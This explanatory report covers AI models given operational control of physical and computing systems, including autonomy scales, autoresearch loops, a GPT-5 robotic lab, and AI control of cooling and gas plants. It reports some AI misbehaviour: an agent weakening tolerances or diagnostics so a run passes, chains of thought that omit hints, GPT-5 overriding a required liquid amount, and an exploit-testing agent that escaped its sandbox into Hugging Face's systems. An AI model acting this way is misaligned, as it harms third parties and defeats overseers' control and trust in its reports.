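# Giving AI models operational control outside cybersecurity: gains, oversight and the risks of opaque systems

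## What does it mean to hand operational control to an AI model?

Operational control is the authority to change a running system directly, without a person approving each change. Simple machines such as thermostats have long had this authority, and organisations now also give it to AI models that run cooling plants, laboratory instruments, insulin pumps and shops. Some of these models are neural networks trained for a single job, and others are general-purpose language models like those behind chatbots. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that in scientific computing, models that used to prepare inputs and read logs now change configurations and submit jobs.

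### From a thermostat to an agent

A thermostat is a simple example of a control loop. A sensor measures the room temperature, say 18 degrees. The controller, which is whatever chooses the next action, compares that reading with the setpoint, a target someone has chosen, say 20 degrees. It switches the heater on, the room warms, and the sensor measures the new temperature, which starts the loop again. The controller's whole rule fits in a sentence, and anyone who has read it can predict what the thermostat will do at any temperature. But the rule is crude because it ignores tomorrow's weather, the price of electricity and whether anyone is home.

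A trained network can replace such a rule. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, built one for heating. Their network takes in the room's temperature and power use, the occupancy, the electricity price and short-term forecasts, and moves the thermostat's setpoint slightly up or down. The existing low-level controller still drives the heat pump, and the software clips every setpoint to a comfort range. The network learned its rule, with no programmer writing it, through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Here the score combined electricity cost, comfort and strain on the equipment. The training software changed 25 properties of the simulated building from one episode to the next so that the network would also work in buildings it had not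 been trained on. In a simulated building with three zones, Boitel and Zhang report a "cost" 67.9% below that of a fixed setpoint. This figure is not an energy saving, because the "cost" includes penalties for discomfort and strain, and the network has not yet run a real building.

A language model can fill the same role. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated office with five zones. Every 15 minutes, the software describes the building's state in text: temperatures, humidity, where people are, the weather, the power draw, which sensors and air units belong to which zone, and what happened over the last ten steps. The model returns a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. The software checks the setpoints against the permitted bounds, the simulator applies them, and the outcome goes into the next prompt.

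So far the language model does the same job as the network, which can only move a setpoint. But a language model can also write emails, run code or place orders if someone connects it to the tools for doing so. A language model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps is an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a system $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $M$ is the model, $E$ is the environment it acts on, and $U$ is the person or institution that grants it authority. $H$ is the harness, meaning all the software in between: prompts, tools, memory, stored passwords and approval steps. On this account, how much an agent can do depends on the harness as much as on the model. Even a weak model can do a lot of damage if the harness gives it broad credentials.

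### Who can stop an action, and when

People who design automation have long ranked it by how much it does without a human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the human factors design standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reprints a version of the scale. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

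| Rung | Who can stop an action, and when | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises | The person who would carry it out, at any point before doing so | Nothing happens |
| The model acts after approval | The approver, by refusing before the action starts | Nothing happens |
| The model acts while a person can veto | The person on watch, during a set delay before the action | The action goes ahead |
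| The model acts alone within limits | Automatic limits, before an action that would break them; a person can only halt the system or correct it later | The action goes ahead, if it is within the limits |

The biggest step in handing over control is the move from requiring a supervisor's approval to giving the supervisor only a veto. If the supervisor is distracted, a system that needs approval waits, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Operational control therefore starts at the veto stage, and a company can reach that stage without changing the model, by changing what the software does when nobody responds. Google moved its data-centre cooling from AI advice to direct AI control.

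The scale that the FAA reprints has four levels above the veto, and they differ only in whether the system tells people about an action it has already taken: always, on request, when it judges this necessary, or never. These reports come too late to stop that action, but they matter a good deal for stopping the next one. Under the FAA standard, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with more uncertainty and risk, which rules out even the level at which the system acts once a person approves.

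Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Developers can build a very capable agent that consults its user before every step, or let a weak one with only a calculator run unattended all day. The paper's scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise steer the agent. When the user is an approver, the agent asks about the kinds of action the user listed beforehand and about obstacles it can't get past, and does everything else by itself. One agent can therefore operate at two levels at once, so its level has to be judged separately for each type of action.

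Zhu and Cai dislike any single ladder of autonomy because they think it hides what matters most for usefulness and risk. They would also ask how long the agent's goals, memory and permissions last, and how directly its actions reach the world. Their complaint is fair, because an agent that acts alone in a simulator its owner can reset is less worrying than one that has had standing access to a live plant for months, even if a person nominally holds a veto. The ladder shows only who can stop an action on paper, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

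### What the owner hands over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent account of this kind of handover. It distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into pieces. Delegation is a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, boundaries and intent and some basis for trust between the parties. The paper proposes a framework without testing it, but several of its distinctions are useful for operational control. One is whether an action can be reversed. A person can delete a drafted email but can't recall a sent one or a financial trade, so irreversible actions call for tighter limits on authority. Another is between narrow execution, where the agent follows a strict specification, and open-ended delegation, where it may break up the objective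 and pursue sub-goals of its own.

Giving a model authority is as easy as issuing a password. It is much less clear whether accountability transfers too, and DeBardeleben argues that it doesn't. A scientist who quietly loosens a check to make a run look successful knows that this may hurt them later, and that knowledge influences them before they act. A model has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it off afterwards, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues propose substitutes, including reputation scores and a financial stake that the agent forfeits if it breaks its contract. These could well make the firms behind agents more careful, but they don't obviously answer DeBardeleben's argument, since the forfeited money belongs to whoever funded the account. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against firms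 evading accountability by keeping a human in the chain who has no meaningful control, to absorb the blame.

"Control" can mean choosing the actions, choosing the goal or changing the limits. In the simulated office of Bhatt and colleagues, the model only chooses the actions. The researchers set the goal, which is to reduce discomfort in occupied zones while using less energy. The operating limits were also fixed, with heating setpoints between 12 and 23.25 degrees and cooling setpoints between 23.25 and 30. The model can choose poor setpoints within those ranges, but it can't remove comfort from the goal or raise a setpoint to 35 degrees.

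The separation is easy to lose with a general-purpose agent. DeBardeleben describes an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It can read the error logs, edit the run's configuration and resubmit. If the run failed because something in the physics was unstable, the agent could add artificial damping, loosen the tolerance for how precise an answer must be, or drop the diagnostic that flagged the problem. Any of these might make the job finish, and all are ordinary edits that the agent has permission to make, but loosening the tolerance or dropping the diagnostic changes a limit. The agent got that power through its write access to the configuration file, without anyone deciding to grant it. People keep control of the limits only if they store them where the agent can't edit them, so handing over operational control is partly a matter of credentials and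 permissions.

### Three ways a model can be opaque

All of this would matter less if people could look inside the controller and see why it was about to act, as they can with a thermostat. A model is opaque when nobody can reliably tell why it takes an action, either from its inner workings or from its own explanation.

An AI model's inner workings are a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by engineers. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Anthropic's Interpretability Research*, the page where the AI company Anthropic collects its attempts to decode them, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". One obstacle the Transformer Circuits Thread describes is that networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, so inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little. Small single-task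 networks have unreadable weights too. Boitel and Zhang say that acting through a thermostat preserves interpretability. This is true of the action, since anyone can read "21 degrees" off the display, but the display doesn't show why the network chose that temperature.

Language models can produce explanations in words, but these aren't a reliable way around this problem because they can omit what influenced the answer. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test for these omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer to B, the written reasoning should mention it, but often doesn't. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models' chains of thought mentioned relying on a hint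 less than 20% of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models gave substantially more faithful accounts than models without reasoning training, although the testers used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. If that also holds for control work, a written explanation deserves more trust after a hard scheduling problem than after a routine setpoint change, which the model could have made without writing anything. The 20% figure comes from older models answering questions, so it is not a rate for plants or shops. An account can also appear faithful and still leave out the factor a supervisor most needed to see, which *Lie to Me* calls a failure of monitorability.

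The remaining kind of opacity comes from the supplier rather than from how networks compute. Many organisations rent a model that the supplier runs on its own machines and can change. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code, its programming agent. On 4 March 2026 it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it shipped a bug that kept erasing the record of the model's earlier reasoning, so the agent became forgetful and chose tools strangely. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which later testing linked to a 3% drop in quality. By 20 April it had undone all three. The changes affected different users at different times, and from outside they looked like a general decline that was hard to tell from ordinary variation.

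Customers who reached the model through Anthropic's programming interface, rather than through its own products, saw no change, so the fault was in the harness, not the weights. A business that rented the model and harness together would still have been affected. A supplier can also withdraw a model. DeBardeleben says that the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic then briefly suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. A plant that runs a small network on its own computer avoids the risk of withdrawal, though its engineers still can't read the weights.

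### What "outside cybersecurity" covers

Cybersecurity differs from other uses of operational control in its purpose, which is to defend a system against attackers or to attack one. In other fields, the model's job is to run or improve something. It might hold a building at a comfortable temperature, get a simulation to finish correctly, or keep a shop in stock.

DeBardeleben's examples outside cybersecurity include an agent that rescues a physics simulation and one that restarts a service on a supercomputer. The cybersecurity examples include an agent that investigates security alerts and one involved in a July 2026 incident, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. That agent escaped the test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the course of roughly 17,600 actions over several days.

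Agents used outside cybersecurity can still be attacked. A customer may try to trick a shop's agent into an absurd discount, and a thief may steal the password to a cooling plant. These cases still count as outside cybersecurity because the agent's purpose is to sell things or to keep machines cool.

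## How does a system improve once a model can act on it and measure the result?

A model that can change a system and measure the effect can run an improvement loop. It proposes a change, applies it and measures the result. It keeps the change if the measurement improves and reverses it if not, then uses the result to inform the next proposal. Engineers have long tuned machines this way, but a model can do it faster because it proposes changes in seconds and can work all night. The time per trial is then mostly the time the system needs to respond.

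The loop depends on operational control because someone or something has to apply each change. If a person must approve every change, the loop can run only as fast as that person approves them. The loop also needs a metric, which is the number the owner tells the system to improve. The metric stands in for what the owner wants and can miss part of it. Finally, the loop needs rollback, a way to restore the state from before a change. Rollback is trivial for a text file but much harder for a building that has already overheated.

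A model that can run many trials can find improvements even when most of its guesses are poor. If one idea in thirty helps, a team that can run only ten trials has about a 71% chance of finding nothing, while a model that runs 700 should find about 23 that help. Because the trials run on the system the owner wants to improve, they can also reveal facts that no manual contains, such as which liquids a particular laboratory's dispenser handles badly. The resulting improvements fit one site and may help little at another.

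### Autoresearch

The best-known minimal version of this loop comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives a coding agent the program that trains a small language model and leaves the agent to experiment overnight. The agent may edit the file that contains the model's design and the whole training procedure, but not the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The human edits a third file, which holds instructions in plain English. Each trial trains the model for five minutes and produces a single score for how well it predicts text it hasn't seen, which allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy tells users to disable the agent's permissions first, so nobody approves the individual edits.

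The fixed five-minute budget makes very different changes comparable. A bigger model may learn more from each step but takes fewer steps in that time, and the score shows whether the change helped overall. The results also depend on the hardware, since a slower graphics card gets through fewer steps. Karpathy notes that the loop finds the best model for the user's own machine, but that the results aren't comparable with anyone else's.

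In Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, according to Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026). Karpathy then applied those 20 to a larger model and entered the result in a benchmark he maintains for nanochat, his code for training small language models. The benchmark measures how long a machine with eight high-end graphics cards takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records a fall from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%, on 9 March 2026. A second round of autoresearch cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog.

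These are real gains on code that an expert had already tuned by hand. But the previous improvement on the nanochat leaderboard was larger, with the time falling from 2.76 to 2.02 hours after people switched to a better set of training texts. An agent in such a loop can find improvements only in the parts of the system it is allowed to change. In the public version of autoresearch, it couldn't have switched the training texts because it may not edit the file that contains the data preparation.

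Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, took up the idea within days. Kahn reports that an overnight run of 37 experiments on an internal AI model produced a 19% performance gain. A better documented case is Liquid, the open-source software that Shopify uses to turn page templates into web pages. In *3 posts tagged “autoresearch”*, Willison (2026) describes Lütke's proposed change to Liquid, which contains 93 saved edits from around 120 experiments. With the change, Liquid ran a benchmark 53% faster and created 61% fewer objects in memory, even though hundreds of contributors had already worked on the code over 20 years. Many of the edits are tiny, such as one that stores the text form of every whole number from 0 to 999 in advance, which saves 267 conversions per run. Liquid already had 974 automated tests, so an edit that gained speed by breaking a tested feature would have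 failed them.

Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) quotes a post in which Lütke calls the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some edits may suit the benchmark better than real pages. Shopify also seems not to have adopted the change quickly. In early April, cpakman's *Performance* (2026) proposed another speed-up for Liquid that replaced slow text matching in its most frequently run code, which Lütke's version had already largely done.

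Shopify's other figures are harder to judge. According to Ubirata Online, an April 2026 post by David Cortés on Shopify's engineering blog reported unit tests that run 300 times faster and a 65% cut in build time for Polaris, a library of interface components. Staff report such results themselves in an internal channel for autoresearch wins, where failures presumably don't appear. A Shopify engineering blog post reprinted by Fastlane Media Network does include one failure. Before trying the loop, an engineer asked an agent to fix the slow Polaris build in a single attempt, and the agent worked for a long time but produced a version that wouldn't build.

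More trials don't keep improving a system at the same rate. jeremytian's *Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent* describes three such loops, run on an agent that a business was already using. The agent's precision, the share of its positive answers that were right, rose from 0.734 to between 0.818 and 0.877. All three loops found their best version very early and then stalled, despite budgets of tens of thousands of dollars. The post comes from developers of a rival approach, who had a reason to stress the stalling, but they also report that the simple loops comfortably beat the starting point.

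### Choosing what to try next

Every loop has to balance exploitation, which means using the best option found so far or a variation on it, against exploration, which means trying a quite different, uncertain option to learn about it. A loop that only exploits gets stuck at the first decent setting, while one that only explores never uses what it learns. Bayesian optimisation, reinforcement learning and language model agents balance the two differently, and they need different things before they can start.

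Bayesian optimisation suits expensive trials with a modest number of adjustable settings. It needs a list of those settings, a range for each and a score. After every trial it refits a statistical model, the surrogate, which gives each possible combination of settings $x$ a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. A formula then ranks the combinations, and the loop tries the top one. One common formula is

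$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x),$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours exploration. Suppose combination A has a predicted score of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and B has a predicted score of 8 with an uncertainty of 3. With $\beta = 2$, A gets 12 and B gets 14, so the loop tries B even though A looks better on average. If B really does score 8, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the loop goes back to A.

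A weakness of the standard version of this method is that people set the ranges, the goal and the search rule before the first trial, as Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. It also can't easily use expert knowledge recorded in manuals, code or old laboratory notes.

Unlike Bayesian optimisation, which searches for one good combination of settings, reinforcement learning searches for a rule that covers every situation. Boitel and Zhang used it for their heating network. Reinforcement learning can start without examples of good behaviour, but it needs a score and usually a very large number of trials. The system explores by choosing actions partly at random, and its early trials are close to random, so developers tend to begin in a simulator, where a bad action does no damage.

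A language model agent can start from a description of the goal, because its training covered much of what people have tried on similar problems. It can also propose changes that nobody listed as options, such as rewriting part of a program. Within a run, it normally learns by reading the record of earlier trials, while its weights stay the same. This setup doesn't require the agent to keep track of what remains uncertain.

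Kahn reports that some critics of autoresearch said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of tuning AI systems with automated search. Karpathy replied that one branch of AutoML was "totally useless by comparison". In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with classical methods on Karpathy's task. They gave each method 24 hours of training time and repeated every run three times. The classical methods, which could adjust 14 settings, included TPE, a relative of Bayesian optimisation, and CMA-ES, which samples new settings around a moving centre and adapts how widely it samples.

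| Method | Average best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | about 0.991 | – |
| Language model choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Language model editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES combined with a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 17% |

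The language model that could only choose settings did worse than random choice. It took very small steps and settled early in one narrow region. Another method built on the same model explored about as widely as random search, and 48% of its trials ran out of memory even though the model could read the record of every earlier crash. Letting the model edit the code helped a lot. The code-editing agent roughly tied with TPE when it used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

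In the hybrid that ranked first, CMA-ES runs the search. On 30% of the trials, it passes its current centre, its step size and its estimate of which settings move together to the language model, which nearly always overrides CMA-ES's proposal. CMA-ES still updates its search from the result. The same hybrid with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.9766, so much of the hybrid's performance seems to come from the explicit record of the search. The gaps between the top methods are small compared with the variation between runs, and much stronger language models have appeared since, so the exact ranking may no longer hold.

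Brunzema and colleagues reverse this arrangement by putting the agent in charge and letting it consult a Bayesian optimiser as a tool, which it can follow, override or reconfigure mid-run. With no prior knowledge of the problem, the agent matched standard Bayesian optimisation, and it did better when given hints in ordinary language.

### GPT-5 in an automated laboratory

A trial in a biology laboratory uses up materials and can take a day, but a system can still improve quickly if it runs thousands of trials in parallel. Smith, Wong and colleagues did this in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by connecting GPT-5, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. OpenAI and Ginkgo funded the work and employed all the paper's authors.

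The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without growing living cells. The metric was the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness.

In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 mixtures, alongside samples of known strength for comparison. Robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates at 30 degrees for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the data, wrote notebook entries on the results and designed the next batch. People prepared and loaded the supplies, and also changed quite a lot during the experiment.

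| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted several stock liquids after GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave different yields |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Asked GPT-5 to rank the extra reagents it had suggested, then bought the available ones for later rounds |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Afterwards, switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract |
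| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, analysis software, fuller data and a rival group's paper |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Began selecting designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against a checklist from human experts |

The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. In later tests in small tubes, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the recipe Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39.

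It's hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved. Performance jumped in the fourth round, which was the first with the new DNA template and extract, as well as the internet, the computer and the rival paper. Smith and colleagues credit these changes together. They didn't run the loop with only some of them, or let a classical optimiser design plates from the same materials, so the effects can't be separated.

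At $422 a gram and 3.04 grams per litre, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,283, which is $393 less than a litre of the rival one. Cell extract and DNA account for over 90% of the rival recipe's cost, and its other ingredients total only about $143 a litre, so at least $250 of the saving must come from using less extract and DNA. The best new mixtures use less of both, but Ginkgo's standard protocol set those amounts, so this part of the saving seems to be due more to people than to GPT-5's choice of ingredients.

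GPT-5 more plausibly helped lower the cost by raising the yield, since getting more protein from the same extract and DNA reduces the cost per gram. Smith and colleagues found higher yields in mixtures with more buffer, which keeps the acidity steady, and in mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive. Before it was given the rival paper, GPT-5 had also suggested several ingredients that proved central to that paper's recipe. But the better template and extract may have raised the yield too. Smith and colleagues took the rival's $698 from published figures. Making the rival recipe with their own extract would have been a fairer comparison, but they didn't do this.

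A runtime check tested each of GPT-5's plate designs before the robots could run it, and rejected any with the wrong layout, missing controls, unavailable ingredients or forbidden volumes. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. Of the 480 plates that ran, two had basic flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a base liquid to make room for other ingredients, which left too much in the wells. The team added a rule against this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, which can't make protein. That design passed because the check could confirm that the robots were able to carry it out, but not that the experiment made sense. The rate of flawed plates that Smith and colleagues report, less than 1%, is therefore the rate for GPT-5 and the check together.

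The sources give different totals for how much the loop tested. In their results, Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. The figures for the six rounds add up to 480 plates but only 28,008 mixtures. Their discussion gives over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses these larger figures and assigns them to the same six rounds. Neither source explains the difference. The extra 100 plates may have been pilots or repeats outside the rounds, but that is a guess. The $422 figure doesn't depend on these totals, because it comes from the separate tests in tubes.

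It is also unclear how far the result extends to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve others, and it produced only six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

### How much of a reported gain is luck?

Autoresearch and the Ginkgo loop both picked winners from many noisy measurements. This inflates the apparent gain even if each measurement is fair, because the winner is more likely than the rest to have had a lucky reading.

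Suppose that all 700 changes in a loop do nothing, and that scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The loop measures the starting version once and afterwards keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the starting score. The second has to beat two earlier scores, and since any of the three is equally likely to be the highest, its chance is one in three. Change number $k$ survives with probability $1/(k+1)$, so the loop can expect to keep

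$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{701}\approx 6.1$$

changes. The highest of 700 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the loop reports a gain of about $3.1\sigma$. Its log shows six improvements and a rising line, and the final version is no better than the first. About half of the six arrive within the first 30 or so trials. The pattern of early progress followed by a plateau, which jeremytian observed, is therefore also what pure noise would produce.

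Real loops contain some useful changes, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that case. Let the true effects of $K$ candidate changes vary with standard deviation $s$ and the measurement errors with standard deviation $e$. Leaving aside any error that all the candidates share, the best-looking candidate overstates its true effect on average by

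$$\left(1-\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\right)\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If $s=0$, this is the case above, and with 700 candidates the whole $3.1e$ is an illusion. If the true effects vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is real.

Hu and Tang measured how far scores overstate accuracy in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. A loop that judged each rewrite on 16 test questions ended with a score 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 questions it had never used. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts in a similar way, on sorting bank customers' queries. With 16 questions for selection, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was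 1.2. Stricter rules for accepting a change didn't improve the final results in their tests.

Retesting did help. The owner runs the first and last versions again on fresh data that wasn't used to choose between versions, and compares those scores. In the example where nothing works, the expected difference is now zero. With five fresh runs of each version, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{2/5}\,\sigma$, or about $0.63\sigma$, so a claimed gain of $3.1\sigma$ would be easy to expose as false. Hu and Tang retested on 64 unused questions, which used a tenth of the resources that the loop did. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They note that 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, and that measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take several hundred questions. The data also stays fresh only if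 nobody uses it to choose between versions.

Karpathy's 20 useful changes are well above the six or so expected from noise, since that count has a standard deviation of only about 2.3. His move to a larger model is better evidence. The search used a 12-layer model, and the benchmark run used a 24-layer one, trained for hours and scored on a separate set of 22 tests. This checks both for lucky readings and for whether the changes work beyond short runs of a small model. Such a transfer can fail, as it did for a setting Karpathy had tuned earlier on the 12-layer model, the amount of text processed per update. According to the leaderboard notes, he later had to double it for a 26-layer model.

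The benchmark is noisy. Karpathy had run the previous record seven times with identical settings, and three of the scores fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. He ran the new version five times, and it averaged 0.2690 despite training on less text. That average is higher than the best of the earlier seven scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The new version beat the old one only narrowly on the smoother measure that autoresearch had optimised, so Karpathy decided not to shorten the training any further.

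The transfer tested the 20 changes together, so some of them may be useless or harmful. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran similar loops to speed up training, removed its own accepted changes one at a time to check whether each one helped. Some were harmful, and removing them and retuning some settings cut about 20 training steps from its record.

The Ginkgo result holds up fairly well against this kind of error. Smith and colleagues retested their leading mixtures in fresh reactions and listed six, which cost between $422 and $470 a gram. The six mixtures have such similar yields that their ranking may be partly luck, but even the most expensive costs about a third less than the rival's published figure.

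## How large are the gains when AI runs physical processes?

To measure how much energy an AI controller saves at a cooling plant, the owner has to estimate how much the plant would have used without it. Energy use changes with the weather, the load and the state of the equipment, and the owner can't rerun the same month with a different controller. The estimate can come from the plant's own past, from a simulator or, best of all, from a randomised trial, where only chance decides who gets the AI. Outside medicine, almost all the published gains from AI control were estimated in one of the first two ways.

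### Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers must remove. In 2016 Google announced that neural networks from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used to cool a data centre by 40%. One group of networks was trained on past sensor readings to predict the site's energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could rule out settings that would break an operating limit. The system only recommended changes, which the site's operators vetted and carried out.

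Google tested the system at a live data centre by switching the recommendations on and off, and published a graph of a typical day. This is a fairly good comparison, because the equipment stays the same and the weather changes little from hour to hour. But one day's graph doesn't show how often Google repeated the test or whether the saving held in other seasons. The announcement also gives the result both as "up to 40 percent" and as a consistent 40%, which are different claims.

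The 40% applies only to cooling. Google measured efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The saving was 15% of the overhead, the part of PUE above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, overhead uses 10 units of energy for every 100 that reach the computers. A 15% cut reduces those 10 units to 8.5 and lowers the building's total consumption by about 1.4%, which is still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size.

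The operators themselves suggested direct control. They had learned some useful habits from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that followed. Every five minutes, or up to 288 times a day, the AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre. The local control system checks the instructions and carries them out.

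Google kept this version within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. A narrow range keeps a controller away from conditions on which it has little data, but it may exclude some of the most efficient settings. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. It also gave the controller eight safety mechanisms, including an override for operators.

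When direct control began, energy use per ton of cooling was 12% below the historical baseline. Nine months later it was about 30% below. This comparison is weaker than the 2016 on-off test because other changes after the baseline period, such as a new chiller or a mild winter, could make the AI's effect look larger or smaller than it was, and Gamble and Gao don't mention adjusting for them.

They attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to the growth in training data, from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. This is plausible, and one operator describes how the system learned to use winter weather to make colder water. But their graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure. If its early points included months before direct control began, the line would have kept rising as those months dropped out, even if the controller never improved. The graph therefore doesn't show how much of the rise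 came from learning.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Raw natural gas often contains acidic gases such as hydrogen sulphide, which plants must remove before the gas can be used. At the Fadhili Gas Plant, owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, a liquid containing amines absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the liquid so it can be reused. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several of its "AI agents" now control this process directly (Yokogawa, 2025). The agents are controllers that Yokogawa trained for one task by reinforcement learning, not language models.

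Yokogawa first trained the controllers and evaluated their reliability in a simulator it had built of the plant. It then introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they ran the unit's core process. Engineers call this a staged rollout if the controllers are given more authority only when the results of the previous stage support it. The controllers work through the plant's existing control system, which left the safety interlocks fully intact, according to Engineer Live's *AI agency*. Interlocks are automatic mechanisms that act regardless of the controller's commands, for example by shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high.

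In its initial figures, Yokogawa reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, that the process was steadier, and that operators intervened manually far less often. It doesn't state which period it used for comparison, or whether the plant was processing the same amount of equally acidic gas. If less gas had come in, the unit would have needed less amine and steam under any controller. Yokogawa also sells the system, and was still evaluating it in detail when it published the figures. The drop in manual interventions is some evidence that the process was steadier, though operators may also intervene less when their managers want a new system to run undisturbed.

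### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine built to study and eventually exploit nuclear fusion. It uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Some instabilities in the plasma grow within milliseconds, too fast for a human operator to control, so tokamaks already need automatic controllers. The useful comparison is therefore between neural networks and ordinary automatic controllers.

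In *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe PACMAN, a common framework they built for running neural networks on DIII-D, a large tokamak in San Diego. PACMAN collects the measurements, runs the networks, turns their outputs into commands and limits every command to a fixed range. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that the work was published in *Nuclear Fusion* and that a full cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. Both the cycle time and how much the network decides depend on the task.

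| Task | What the network contributes | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Following a pressure target and improving the plasma's heat insulation | It chooses the power of the heating beams and microwaves, within fixed limits | 50 ms |
| Avoiding tearing modes, a magnetic instability | It estimates the risk, and a simple rule re-aims the microwaves | Under 10 ms |
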